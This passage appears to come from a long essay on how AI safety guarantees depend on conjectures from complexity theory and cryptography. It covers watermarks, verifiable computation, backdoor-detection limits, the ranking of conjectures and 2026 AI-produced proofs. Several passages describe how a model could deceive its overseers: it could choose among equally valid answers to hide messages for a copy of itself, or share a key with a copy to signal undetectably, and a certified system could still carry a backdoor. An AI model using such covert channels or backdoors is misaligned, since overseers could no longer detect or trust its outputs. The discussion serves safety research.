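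To someone without the key, the string is a list of noisy parity equations in an unknown secret. Such a list looks random if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. The hidden checks must also be hard to find without the key. Christ and Gunn base the construction on either of two assumptions. One is a stronger form of LPN, which rules out attacks taking about 2^√n steps. The other is ordinary LPN plus the conjecture that it is hard to find a few sparse equations planted among random ones.

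The model then uses the codeword to choose each bit of its output. If the next bit should be 1 with probability 0.3, the model outputs 0 when the codeword bit is 0, and outputs 1 with probability 0.6 when the codeword bit is 1. Because the codeword looks random, the overall probability of a 1 still looks like 0.3. The detector treats each mismatch between the output and the codeword as another error.

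No watermark survives every edit, because someone who can keep rewriting a text without spoiling it will eventually remove the mark.

A missing watermark therefore shows little, and the text may also come from a model that doesn't use one. Finding a watermark is good evidence that the key holder's model wrote most of the words, but someone may have edited the text to change its meaning. For example, an editor can reverse a watermarked safety instruction by adding the word "not", and a more robust watermark is more likely to survive that edit.

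### A valid certificate from a harmful system

| Tool | What it certifies | Hardness assumption | What a harmful system could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-proving model | This answer is correct | None, if the verifier is sound against every prover | Correctly answer a question that helps an attacker |
| Trained verifier | A particular model was convinced | None that would give a guarantee | Find a false claim that the verifier accepts |
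| Short argument for a robust computation | This program gives this result | Collision-resistant hashing | Run a program that contains a backdoor |
| Updatable argument with signed sources | The same, using the answers that the sources signed | LWE | Choose misleading questions |
| Watermark | Most of the wording came from the key holder's model | One-way functions, or LPN in the forms above | Write something harmful and mark it |

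Certifying a computation may not provide reassurance, as the tax office's fraud detector shows. Its supplier could attach to every verdict a valid argument that the agreed network produced it. The arguments would still be valid when the backdoor let a fraudulent return through, because the backdoor is part of the agreed network.

A system can also pursue other aims while giving correct answers. The proof for 212 and 159 could use 4 and −5 instead of 1 and −1, since 4 × 212 − 5 × 159 is also 53, and infinitely many other pairs work. A model could choose among them to pass a message to another copy of itself, and the verifier would accept every proof. AISI worries that in tasks such as research advice, where many answers are equally good, a system might pick one that hides information for later misbehaviour. One suggested remedy is to accept only answers with a prescribed hash value, but a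 model could keep rewording its preferred answer until it had that value.

The mathematics of undetectable watermarks also applies to secret messages between copies of a model. If two copies share a key and one-way functions exist, they can hide a signal in ordinary-looking text that no efficient overseer without the key can detect.

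## How much confidence do the conjectures deserve?

Nobody can prove any of these conjectures, so researchers judge them on indirect evidence: how long people have failed to refute them, what experts believe, which theorems link one hard problem to another, and whether anyone can win a public challenge. ETH appears to be false even though attempts to refute it failed for 27 years, which suggests that such evidence can be unreliable.

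### Failed attacks

P ≠ NP has the longest track record. People have wanted fast algorithms for NP-complete problems since the early 1970s, in fields as different as scheduling, chip design and biology. All these problems reduce to one another, so a fast algorithm for any of them would have refuted the conjecture.

The record for ETH looked almost as good. In 1999 Uwe Schöning found an algorithm that solves 3SAT in about 1.334ⁿ steps, and twenty years later the best known algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ. The base seemed to be levelling off well above 1, as ETH predicts. But most of the improvements refined one of two search methods, so there were far fewer independent attempts than papers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's new algorithm does more than ETH forbids, because it counts the satisfying assignments exactly rather than only deciding whether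 one exists.

Hundreds of papers relied on ETH. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thinks about 50 of his own may become irrelevant or need another look. ETH's popularity was never evidence that it is true, because a paper that assumes a conjecture doesn't test it unless it derives something people can check. Specialists disagreed about ETH more than its popularity suggests. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Ryan Williams, a longtime sceptic, felt vindicated and that Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose ETH, was surprised.

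ETH is also a riskier claim than P ≠ NP because it specifies a rate of growth. A faster algorithm could refute ETH while still being much too slow to refute P ≠ NP.

### What the experts say

William Gasarch has polled theorists three times on whether P equals NP. For the first poll, Gasarch (2002) emailed theorists whose addresses he had and posted to newsgroups. He got 100 answers, 61 of them for P ≠ NP. The third poll appeared in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), which lists 126 of 152 answers for P ≠ NP in 2012 and 109 of 124 in 2019.

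In Gasarch's polls, the share of respondents who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 88 per cent in 2019, but most of the rise probably comes from the way he asked. Twenty-two people said they didn't know in 2002, whereas respondents in 2019 could answer only yes or no. Among those who chose a side, the share for P ≠ NP barely changed, at 87 per cent in 2002, 91 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019.

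Among the 2019 respondents Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem, 99 per cent chose P ≠ NP. Only 62 per cent of this group thought that factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm, and 31 per cent thought that it has one. Among all respondents, 88 of 103 said that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which implies NP ≠ coNP. Gasarch did not ask about ETH. One respondent, Paul Beame, suggested that he should, and thought it plausible that a stronger version of ETH was false even if P ≠ NP.

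These polls add little evidence beyond the record of failed attacks, because the respondents' opinions come largely from that record. They are still more informative than the claimed proofs. Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP (2020), a blog on complexity theory, cites a list, last updated in 2016, of 116 claims to have settled the question, with 62 for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. Experts have accepted none of them.

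### Why there are no proofs

The barriers of relativization, algebrization and natural proofs suggest that the available methods could not have proved P ≠ NP even if it is true, so fifty years without a proof may not be a sign that it is false.

A proof relativizes if it would still work when every algorithm could consult the same black box. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described two boxes that such a proof cannot cope with:

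- One box instantly says who wins any game of alternating choices. With its help, polynomial-time algorithms can solve everything in PSPACE. Short checkable proofs add nothing to that, so P = NP in a world with this box.
- The other box says yes to at most one secret string of each length. The string itself is a short proof that it exists, but an algorithm may need about 2ⁿ questions to find it. In a world with this box, P ≠ NP.

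Suppose algorithms can query an oracle, a black box that answers certain questions in one step. With some oracles P equals NP, and with others it does not. A proof that works for every oracle therefore cannot settle P versus NP in either direction. Diagonalisation, the method Turing used for the halting problem, gives proofs of this kind.

The proof that IP = PSPACE avoids this barrier by turning a formula into a polynomial, which requires seeing the formula. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the barrier to cover this technique and called the new barrier algebrization. They let algorithms also evaluate a polynomial that agrees with the box on all strings of 0s and 1s, and showed that proofs that still hold after this change cannot settle P versus NP.

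Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the natural-proofs barrier in 1994. Many proofs of circuit lower bounds identify a property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. Suppose someone found such a property for functions of 24 bits and circuits of up to 100,000 gates, and could test for it in time proportional to the square of the size of the function's truth table. The table has 2²⁴ entries, or about 17 million, so the test would take about 2⁴⁸ steps, or about three days at a billion steps per second.

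The same test would break AES. With a secret key and all but 24 input bits fixed, each output bit of AES is a function of the remaining 24 bits. This function has a circuit of well under 100,000 gates, so it lacks the property, but a random function would probably have it. An attacker could therefore tell AES from a random function in three days, although the best known attack takes about as long as trying 2¹²⁸ keys. In general, if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no proof of this type can show that an NP problem needs circuits larger than every polynomial.

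So the barriers weaken one argument against P ≠ NP, but they don't support P ≠ NP. Relativization and algebrization also rule out proofs of P = NP that use the same techniques. The natural-proofs barrier is a little different, because it depends on a cryptographic conjecture that implies P ≠ NP.

### From the worst case to the typical case

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances, and a theorem about lattices provides some assurance that LWE is one. A lattice is the set of points reached by adding and subtracting whole multiples of given vectors. For the vectors (8, 5) and (5, 3), repeated subtraction gives (3, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1) and finally (1, 0), which is a shortest nonzero vector in this lattice. A method like this always works quickly in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to get anywhere near the shortest nonzero vector of every lattice in many hundreds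 of dimensions.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found the first connection between the hardest lattices and random instances of a related problem, and in 2005 Oded Regev proved one for LWE. Regev showed that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest vector in *every* lattice, to within a factor polynomial in the dimension n. So if this estimation is hard for quantum computers on some lattices, random LWE instances are hard too. Random formulas built from blocks like φ lack this guarantee, since they were easy even though 3SAT may be hard in the worst case. Nobody has proved anything comparable to Regev's theorem for factoring or AES, and the known results for LPN are much weaker.

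Regev's theorem doesn't base the hardness of LWE on P ≠ NP, however. Estimating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a factor of about √n is in both NP and coNP, so it cannot be NP-complete unless NP = coNP, and the theorem needs larger factors. LWE therefore depends on a separate assumption that these lattice problems are hard, which could be false even if P ≠ NP.

### Can anyone post a challenge?

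Researchers can test some conjectures with public challenges. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a 129-digit product of two primes and estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. A team with about 1,600 computers factored it in 1994 after eight months. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit challenge number; RSA keys in use typically have at least 2,048 bits. A series of challenges of increasing size gives early warning when attacks improve gradually.

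P ≠ NP allows no such test, because for any single instance, some program solves it. In 2003 Moni Naor proposed classifying cryptographic assumptions by whether a challenger can efficiently check that someone has broken them. LWE and LPN do well by this standard, because the challenger makes up the clues and so knows the secret. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does badly, because an attacker who wants to refute an obfuscator's security must produce two circuits that behave identically and then tell their obfuscated versions apart. The challenger has no efficient way to check that the two circuits behave identically, since that problem is coNP-complete.

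The no-coincidence conjecture has a similar problem, because in general nobody can check efficiently that a large circuit has no bad inputs.

Challenges to break small versions of a scheme don't always give early warning that the full-size version is weak. Microsoft offered money for breaking two small versions of SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. In 2021 Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto broke the smaller one with a search that would have taken far too long on full-size keys, so those still seemed safe. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a different attack that broke both small versions in a few minutes each and a full-size version in about an hour.

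### Breaks and false alarms

SIKE was a candidate in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose new encryption standards. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves. The scheme also required users to publish where the map sends certain points. Castryck and Decru used this extra information and a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to break SIKE. Their attack solves the special version of the problem that SIKE needed, but the general problem of finding such a map still seems hard.

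Peter Shor's 1994 discovery of a fast quantum algorithm for factoring had much wider effects. To see how it works for 15, consider the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 15, which are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then repeat with a period of 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. The same idea usually works for a number of any size if one can find the period, which a quantum computer could do efficiently. A similar algorithm breaks Diffie–Hellman. Factoring may still be hard for ordinary computers, but a conjecture about hardness now has to state which kind of computer it covers.

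On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with some choices of modulus and error size. The claim did not cover the sizes used in the schemes NIST had chosen, but if correct it would have made cryptographers doubt lattice-based cryptography in general. Eight days later Chen announced that Hongxun Wu and, independently, Thomas Vidick had found a mistake in one step, which he did not know how to fix. The failure of a serious attack slightly supports the conjecture that LWE is hard. But specialists needed more than a week to find the mistake, so they evidently had no general reason to think such an attack impossible.

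### How iO became more credible

The first candidate for iO, which appeared in 2013, relied on new mathematical objects called multilinear maps. Cryptographers soon broke many of the proposals for building these maps, and for several years they hoped that iO existed but had little evidence for it.

In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed iO from four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons, and they later managed without one of the four, LWE. The three that remain are:

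- a version of LPN with numbers modulo a large prime, in which only a small share of the clues are wrong;
- the existence of local pseudorandom generators, like those Daniely and Vardi used for their results on learning;
- a standard assumption about elliptic curves with a special operation called a pairing.

Each assumption has to hold even against attacks that take somewhat more than polynomial time. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and the three are independent, the construction has about a 73 per cent chance of being secure. If it failed, another construction of iO might still work.

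Shor's algorithm breaks the third assumption, so this construction is not secure against quantum computers. Other proposals might be, but they rest on newer assumptions, some of which cryptographers have already refuted. The impossibility result for backdoor defence is therefore better supported for defenders with ordinary computers than for defenders with quantum ones.

### Mathematics by AI systems in 2026

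In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős described an arrangement, based on a square grid, with n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs for some constant C, and most mathematicians came to believe no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

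The result doesn't directly affect any complexity conjecture, but people had believed the unit-distance conjecture for similar reasons to those given for complexity conjectures. It had stood for nearly 80 years. Mathematicians had also proved that, in a certain sense, it holds for most other ways of measuring distance, but ordinary distance turned out to be an exception. Experiments would have been little help, because n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points.

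Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model's first attempts to attack AES ended with messages saying there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. Human researchers probably also give up early when they expect to find nothing. If few people spend years attacking a conjecture they believe, it has survived fewer attacks than its age suggests.

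OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released around 1 August, includes two results close to these conjectures. In one, OpenAI's model proved that the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given point, is hard to approximate to within a polynomial factor. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, notes that the proof does not need an assumption like unique games. The result is evidence that lattice problems are hard. It can't be extended to the factors that cryptography uses, because for this problem too, NP-hardness at a factor of √n would imply NP = coNP.

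The other result is a lower bound of order n⁴/log n on the size of arithmetic formulas for the permanent, a relative of the determinant that is central to VP versus VNP. Separating VP from VNP requires a bound larger than every polynomial, which the proofs of VP ≠ VNP reported in November would provide. Those proofs would also confirm a prediction, since Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that VP ≠ VNP over the complex numbers if NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits and the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true.

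The model that found the August results also wrote proofs of them in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 2 August that none had been peer reviewed. The criticism that followed was mostly about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* quotes mathematicians who found that two of the results contained earlier ideas without proper citation. Novelty had also been the problem in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 had supposedly solved already had published solutions. These are serious complaints about scholarship, but they do not change how much evidence a theorem provides about a conjecture.

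OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a version in Lean, that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity. This is another case, though unrelated to computational hardness, in which expert opinion turned out to be a poor guide. Diego Córdoba, whose methods the proof builds on, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*) that nobody believed in such a singularity ten years earlier.

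In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the unique games conjecture. Confidence in the conjecture had already fluctuated. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that is much faster than exponential, which suggested that the problem might be easier than typical NP-hard ones. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* recounts that some researchers expected a refutation until a partial proof in 2018 shifted opinion. Barak, who had been one of the most vocal doubters, called the partial proof "very strong evidence" that the conjecture is true.

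Anyone relying on the new proof should wait for specialists to check it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the October results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that some of the manuscripts have no Lean version, and that OpenAI accepts those may contain problems.

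The refutation of ETH is the only one of these results that contradicts a conjecture used in AI safety. According to Enter.co, OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October, and a Lean check followed the next day. *Искусственный интеллект решил 18-летнюю проблему квантовых вычислений* (2026) reports that the company PSI later used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. The proof passed a check in Lean, but academic review was still going on in November. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, and it doesn't protect LWE, which has plenty of structure for a quantum algorithm to exploit.

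Years of failed attacks by people are also weaker evidence for a conjecture now that AI systems can attempt attacks, so the surviving conjectures need a new record of withstanding them. That record will be hard to interpret. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems, and outsiders can't tell how much work the model did on the ones it didn't solve. A company that found a way to break deployed encryption might also keep it secret for a while. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model finds such an attack, and has no settled answer.

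### A true conjecture and a broken key

Most of these conjectures are asymptotic, meaning they concern what happens as the input grows without limit. Concrete security concerns the time needed to break one particular key, so an attack can break a key without refuting any conjecture.

HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had been through two years of expert review and was still a candidate in a NIST competition when Anthropic's model found a better attack in about 60 hours. The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest keys, it cuts the expected number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, it would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. But the attack still takes exponential time, so it does not affect the conjecture that the underlying problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, and HAWK's designers could restore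 the old level of security by doubling the key size. According to Anthropic, the attack does not apply to other lattice schemes in the competition.

The improved attack on AES, by contrast, has no practical effect. It applies to 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which nobody could collect.

A conjecture can also be false without endangering a key. Suppose someone finds an attack that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on keys of n bits. It runs in polynomial time, but for n = 128 it takes 2⁷⁰⁰ steps, far more than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. The attack is faster than exhaustive search only for keys longer than about 1,000 bits, and at that length neither is feasible. In Gasarch's 2019 poll, 50 of the 118 people who answered the question expected a proof of P = NP to have no big effect on practical computing, and several gave similar reasons.

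Limits on learning and verification have the same weakness. The theorems based on LWE show that no efficient algorithm can learn certain networks as their size grows. But if the secret hidden in such a network has only 40 numbers and the errors are small, known lattice methods can recover it on ordinary hardware. The satisfiability hypothesis (SH) also gives no minimum time for verifying a network with 300 hidden units. To apply either kind of theorem to a real system, someone has to work out how long the best known algorithm takes at that size.

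Reductions can be too inefficient to justify the security of practical systems. In theory, any one-way function is enough to build the pseudorandom function behind an undetectable watermark. But the best general constructions turn a one-way function on n bits into a generator whose seed has about n³ bits, or roughly two million bits for n = 128. A practical watermark would use AES or something similar directly, so its security would depend on a specific claim about that function instead of the much safer claim that some one-way function exists. Regev's theorem also gives such a weak guarantee at realistic sizes that designers of lattice schemes choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks require.

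### A ranking

Part of the order below follows from logic, since a conjecture can't be more probable than anything it implies. The rest is a judgement about the asymptotic claims, and neighbouring rows could easily be swapped.

| Rank | Conjecture | Main support | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P ≠ PSPACE | It is true if any of the next five conjectures is true | Nobody has a proof, even for classes this far apart |
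| 2 | P ≠ NP | Fifty years of attacks from many fields; near-unanimity among specialists | Few researchers have tried seriously to prove P = NP |
| 3 | One-way functions exist | Many unrelated candidates, any one of which is enough; attackers have strong motives to break them | All the candidates would fail together if P = NP or if NP were easy on average |
| 4 | NP ≠ coNP | Proofs that some weak proof systems need very long refutations; most polled theorists are committed to it | Much less direct testing than cryptography gets |
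| 5 | LWE is hard, even for quantum computers | Regev's theorem; heavy scrutiny during standardisation | Lattices have a lot of structure, and research on quantum attacks is young |
| 6 | LPN is hard | Decades of study in learning theory and coding; simple public challenges | Only weak links to worst-case problems |
| 7 | iO exists | A construction from three assumptions that researchers had studied for other purposes | All three must hold for that construction, which quantum computers would break; a claimed break is hard to check |
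| 8 | Unique games | The partial proof of 2018; a claimed full proof in 2026 | The claimed proof needs checking; a surprisingly fast algorithm exists |
| 9 | SH | The new 3SAT algorithms do not come close to violating it | It is a claim about exact speed, like ETH, and people have only just begun to attack it with the new methods |
| 10 | The computational no-coincidence conjecture | A general expectation that striking patterns in mathematics have reasons | It dates from 2025, few people have attacked it, and informed researchers disagree about it |
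| 11 | ETH | 27 years without a refutation | Two AI-written refutations, with a Lean check of OpenAI's |

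## Which results would survive if a conjecture were false?

If a conjecture turns out to be false, the theorems that assume it stay true but no longer support their conclusions. A conclusion may still hold for another reason, or the discovery that disproves the conjecture may refute the conclusion too. To see which safety results would be affected, we can consider the possible discoveries one at a time.

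### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, describes five worlds, each consistent with everything proved so far. He illustrates them with Professor Grouse, the teacher who told the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. To get revenge, Grouse looks for a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer Grouse can show to the class.

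- **Algorithmica:** P = NP. Grouse has no chance, because Gauss can quickly find any answer that the class could check.
- **Heuristica:** NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day.
- **Pessiland:** Typical NP problems are hard, but one-way functions don't exist. Grouse can baffle Gauss, but he doesn't know the answers either.
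- **Minicrypt:** One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret in public, does not. Grouse picks x, computes f(x) and asks for an input that gives this output.
- **Cryptomania:** Public-key cryptography exists. Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk in front of Gauss and agree on a problem that only the two of them can solve.

Impagliazzo thought that the real world looked most like Cryptomania.

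### If P = NP

Suppose someone finds a fast, practical algorithm for 3SAT. Developers could then check any ReLU network against linear inequalities, and every safe network would have a short proof of safety. An agent could plan optimally in a list of deterministic environments with traps. (Random transitions might still make planning hard, since P = NP does not imply P = PSPACE.)

Learning would also become easy, because the search for the smallest circuit that fits a set of examples is an NP problem. If the right rule has a description of 10,000 bits, the formula from the section on learning gives about 694,000 examples to learn it with an error of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence. Impagliazzo expected such a learner to learn any task that people can do, using only an expert's examples. Efficient learning also gives an efficient defence against hidden triggers, by the theorem of Christiano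 and colleagues.

If P = NP, encryption, signatures, hash commitments and undetectable watermarks would all fail. Impagliazzo points out that people and computers could no longer prove who they are with information alone, and would have to rely on physical measurements. An inspector could not trust a signed log from a data centre without controlling the cable it came through. Kabanets and Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, sum up this world with phrases such as "AI rules" and "No secrets". The result is mixed for AI safety, since the algorithm that verifies a network would also train much stronger ones and decrypt the files that hold their weights. Verification would also still need a specification, which P = NP would not help anyone write.

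A slow algorithm, like the attack of n¹⁰⁰ steps in the previous section, would change much less. Even an algorithm of n¹⁰ steps would need about 6 × 10²⁴ steps for a network with 300 hidden units, or 68 days on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. For a million units it would need 10⁶⁰ steps. Every theorem that assumes P ≠ NP would become vacuous, and cryptographers would have to replace "no polynomial-time attacker" with claims about specific running times. But developers would go on using the same verification tools, and the same keys would protect their models, at least until somebody found an algorithm with a smaller exponent.

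### If there are no one-way functions

P ≠ NP holds in both Heuristica and Pessiland, so the worst-case theorems about planning and verification still apply. Watermarks, signatures and nearly all other cryptography fail. As a possible exception, *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes that some cryptography for quantum computers might exist without one-way functions.

The two worlds differ in what a learner can do. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, if NP is easy on average, then estimating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy even in the worst case. One can use this estimate to build a learner that works for every small circuit, if an efficient process generates the inputs. A defender with a suspect model could use this learner to check it for hidden triggers on such inputs. In Pessiland, the known guarantee covers only typical circuits from a given source, and a malicious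 supplier would not choose a typical one. Universal prediction is also possible in Pessiland, but only on average.

Heuristica sounds almost as good as Algorithmica for verification, but Impagliazzo gives two reasons for caution: the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think up, and this time can compound when each solution leads to the next problem. If solving takes twice as long as thinking up, the total time triples with every round and grows by a factor of 59,049 after ten. A trained network is the product of an enormous computation, so verifying it might be hard even if NP is easy on average. If training took 10²⁶ steps and verification time grew with the square of that, verification would take 10⁵² steps.

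The other reason concerns design. Suppose an engineer uses a checker that works for most circuits to search for the smallest circuit that meets a specification. Such a circuit is very unusual, so it may be one on which the checker fails. A search for the smallest network that passes a safety check would have the same problem.

Neither world matches everyday experience. The blog post *rethinking hueristica* (2024) observes that people solve many NP problems in practice while cryptography remains secure. Heuristica can't describe this, because it requires NP to be easy on every distribution that an efficient program can sample, including the ones cryptographers design. The verification competition results fit the same pattern, since tools handle many of the networks that people train, but people can also deliberately build hard ones.

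### If only some of the cryptography fails

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) notes that one-way functions are enough to establish the general limit on learning, so that limit survives in Minicrypt. Signatures and the basic undetectable watermark also survive there.

LWE would have to be false in Minicrypt, since it yields public-key encryption. The theorems about shallow networks that depend on LWE would lose their support. So would the theorem about hidden triggers in circuits, because Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed in 2013 that iO and one-way functions also yield public-key encryption. The version of LPN defined in the first section, in which a constant share of the clues are wrong, could survive because the public-key schemes based on LPN need far fewer errors, about one wrong clue in √n.

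If LWE alone were false, fewer results would fail. The later of Jain, Lin and Sahai's two constructions of iO does not use LWE, so the theorem about hidden triggers would stand, as would the general limit on learning. Updatable arguments would fail, and so would most of the encryption that companies are adopting against quantum computers. In 1995 Impagliazzo warned that every known public-key system depended on factoring or a closely related problem, and he saw no replacement. He left out Robert McEliece's 1978 scheme, which is based on error-correcting codes. LWE later provided a replacement, and without it, public-key encryption against ordinary computers would be roughly where it was in 1995. Against quantum computers, which can factor, McEliece's scheme would still be available, but its public keys are very large and far fewer systems use it.

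If only the iO conjecture were false, we would mainly lose the proof that no efficient defender can catch hidden triggers in circuits, but this would not automatically give anyone a working defence. The 2022 theorem about undetectable backdoors would still apply to testers with black-box access, because it relies only on digital signatures.

In the table, "unproved" means that the proof no longer applies but the claim may still be true. Each column assumes that the other conjectures hold unless the discovery would refute them.

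| Result | Assumption | P = NP | P ≠ NP, but no one-way functions | One-way functions, but no public-key cryptography | Only LWE fails | Only iO fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal planning with traps is intractable | P ≠ NP | False for deterministic environments | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| No efficient method verifies every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | False | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
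| Some safe networks have no short proof | NP ≠ coNP | False | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Debate can settle more than a single checkable proof can | NP ≠ PSPACE | Stands if P ≠ PSPACE | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| No efficient learner for all small circuits | One-way functions | False | False in Heuristica; in Pessiland, false for typical circuits | Stands | Stands | Stands |
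| Certain shallow ReLU networks are unlearnable | LWE or a relative | False | False in Heuristica; unproved in Pessiland | Unproved | Unproved | Stands |
| No efficient defence against hidden triggers in circuits | One-way functions and iO | False | False in Heuristica for efficiently sampled inputs; unproved in Pessiland | Unproved | Stands | Unproved |
| Signatures and undetectable watermarks | One-way functions | Fail | Fail | Work | Work | Work |
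| Short arguments from hashing | Collision-resistant hashing | Fail | Fail | May work | Work | Work |
| Updatable arguments | LWE | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Work |
| Proofs that are sound against every prover; limits on queries and communication | None | Stand | Stand | Stand | Stand | Stand |

### Limits that would survive P = NP

Several limits from earlier sections belong in the last row: the bound on statistical-query learners, the minimum number of human judgements a debate requires, and Rice's theorem for programs with unlimited memory.

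*Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* shows that no efficient tester can reconstruct a small circuit exactly by querying it, even with help from an untrusted prover who knows the circuit. Suppose a model takes 128-bit inputs and always outputs 0, and a prover convinces the tester of this. If we then change the output on one random input, a billion queries would have about a 3 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of hitting that input, so the prover can still convince the tester that the model always outputs 0, even though this is now false.

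P = NP would not help this tester, who doesn't have the model's code. It would help anyone who can read the weights, for the reason given in the discussion of Agarwal's second theorem. Access to weights would therefore be even more useful in Algorithmica than it is now.

### How much communication does agreement take?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as agreement between people and AI systems, and asks how much they must communicate to reach it. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has up to D possible states, for example all the conversations a chatbot might have, and a function f that scores each state from 0 to 1.

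Each agent has its own prior probabilities for the states, and ν measures how far apart these priors are. Each agent also has private information that lets it distinguish some states but not others. Agents take turns sending messages, such as the score they currently expect, and each message may let the listeners rule out some states. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

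The idea goes back to Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that rational agents with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. Aaronson showed in 2005 that two such agents can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. Nayebi drops the shared prior and allows many objectives.

The general lower bound is that, for some objectives and private information, every protocol must exchange on the order of

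M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, gives a proof that starts with two agents. Suppose Alice and an AI system, Rob, each hold a private random number between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of the two. Let ε be 0.01 and δ be 0.1. If Rob sends nothing, only about 4 per cent of his possible numbers put his expected score within 0.01 of Alice's. Each bit he sends can at most double that share. Four bits bring it to 64 per cent, so he needs at least five to get above 90.

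Nayebi then adds up this bound over all pairs of agents to get N². This step looks wrong, because one message can serve many pairs. If N agents hold such numbers and the score depends on their sum, they can pass a running total of rounded numbers down a line and send the final total back. Everyone then agrees after about 2N short messages. The two-agent bound is sound, and so is multiplying it by M if each objective depends on separate information.

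Even if we accept N², the bound is small for ordinary numbers. With 5 objectives (M), 100 agents (N) and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 332,000 bits, ignoring the constant factor. This is 42 kilobytes, or roughly 475 seven-bit ratings from each agent. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if M or N is astronomically large. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values and that developers should look for a short list most people accept. That advice is sensible, but the bound supports it only if human values are extremely numerous and largely independent.

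The number of states, D, appears only in a lower bound on communication for a restricted class of protocols. In these protocols, each bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor, and the agents first construct a shared prior by a particular method. The bound is of order M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)). A protocol outside this class might avoid the dependence on D.

### Upper bounds, bounded agents and noise

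Nayebi also gives a protocol that is supposed to reach agreement after at most on the order of

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. The agents exchange expected scores until their information is detailed enough for a shared prior to exist, then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's method. For two agents, one objective, a million states and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 1.01 million messages, nearly all of them spent on finding the shared prior.

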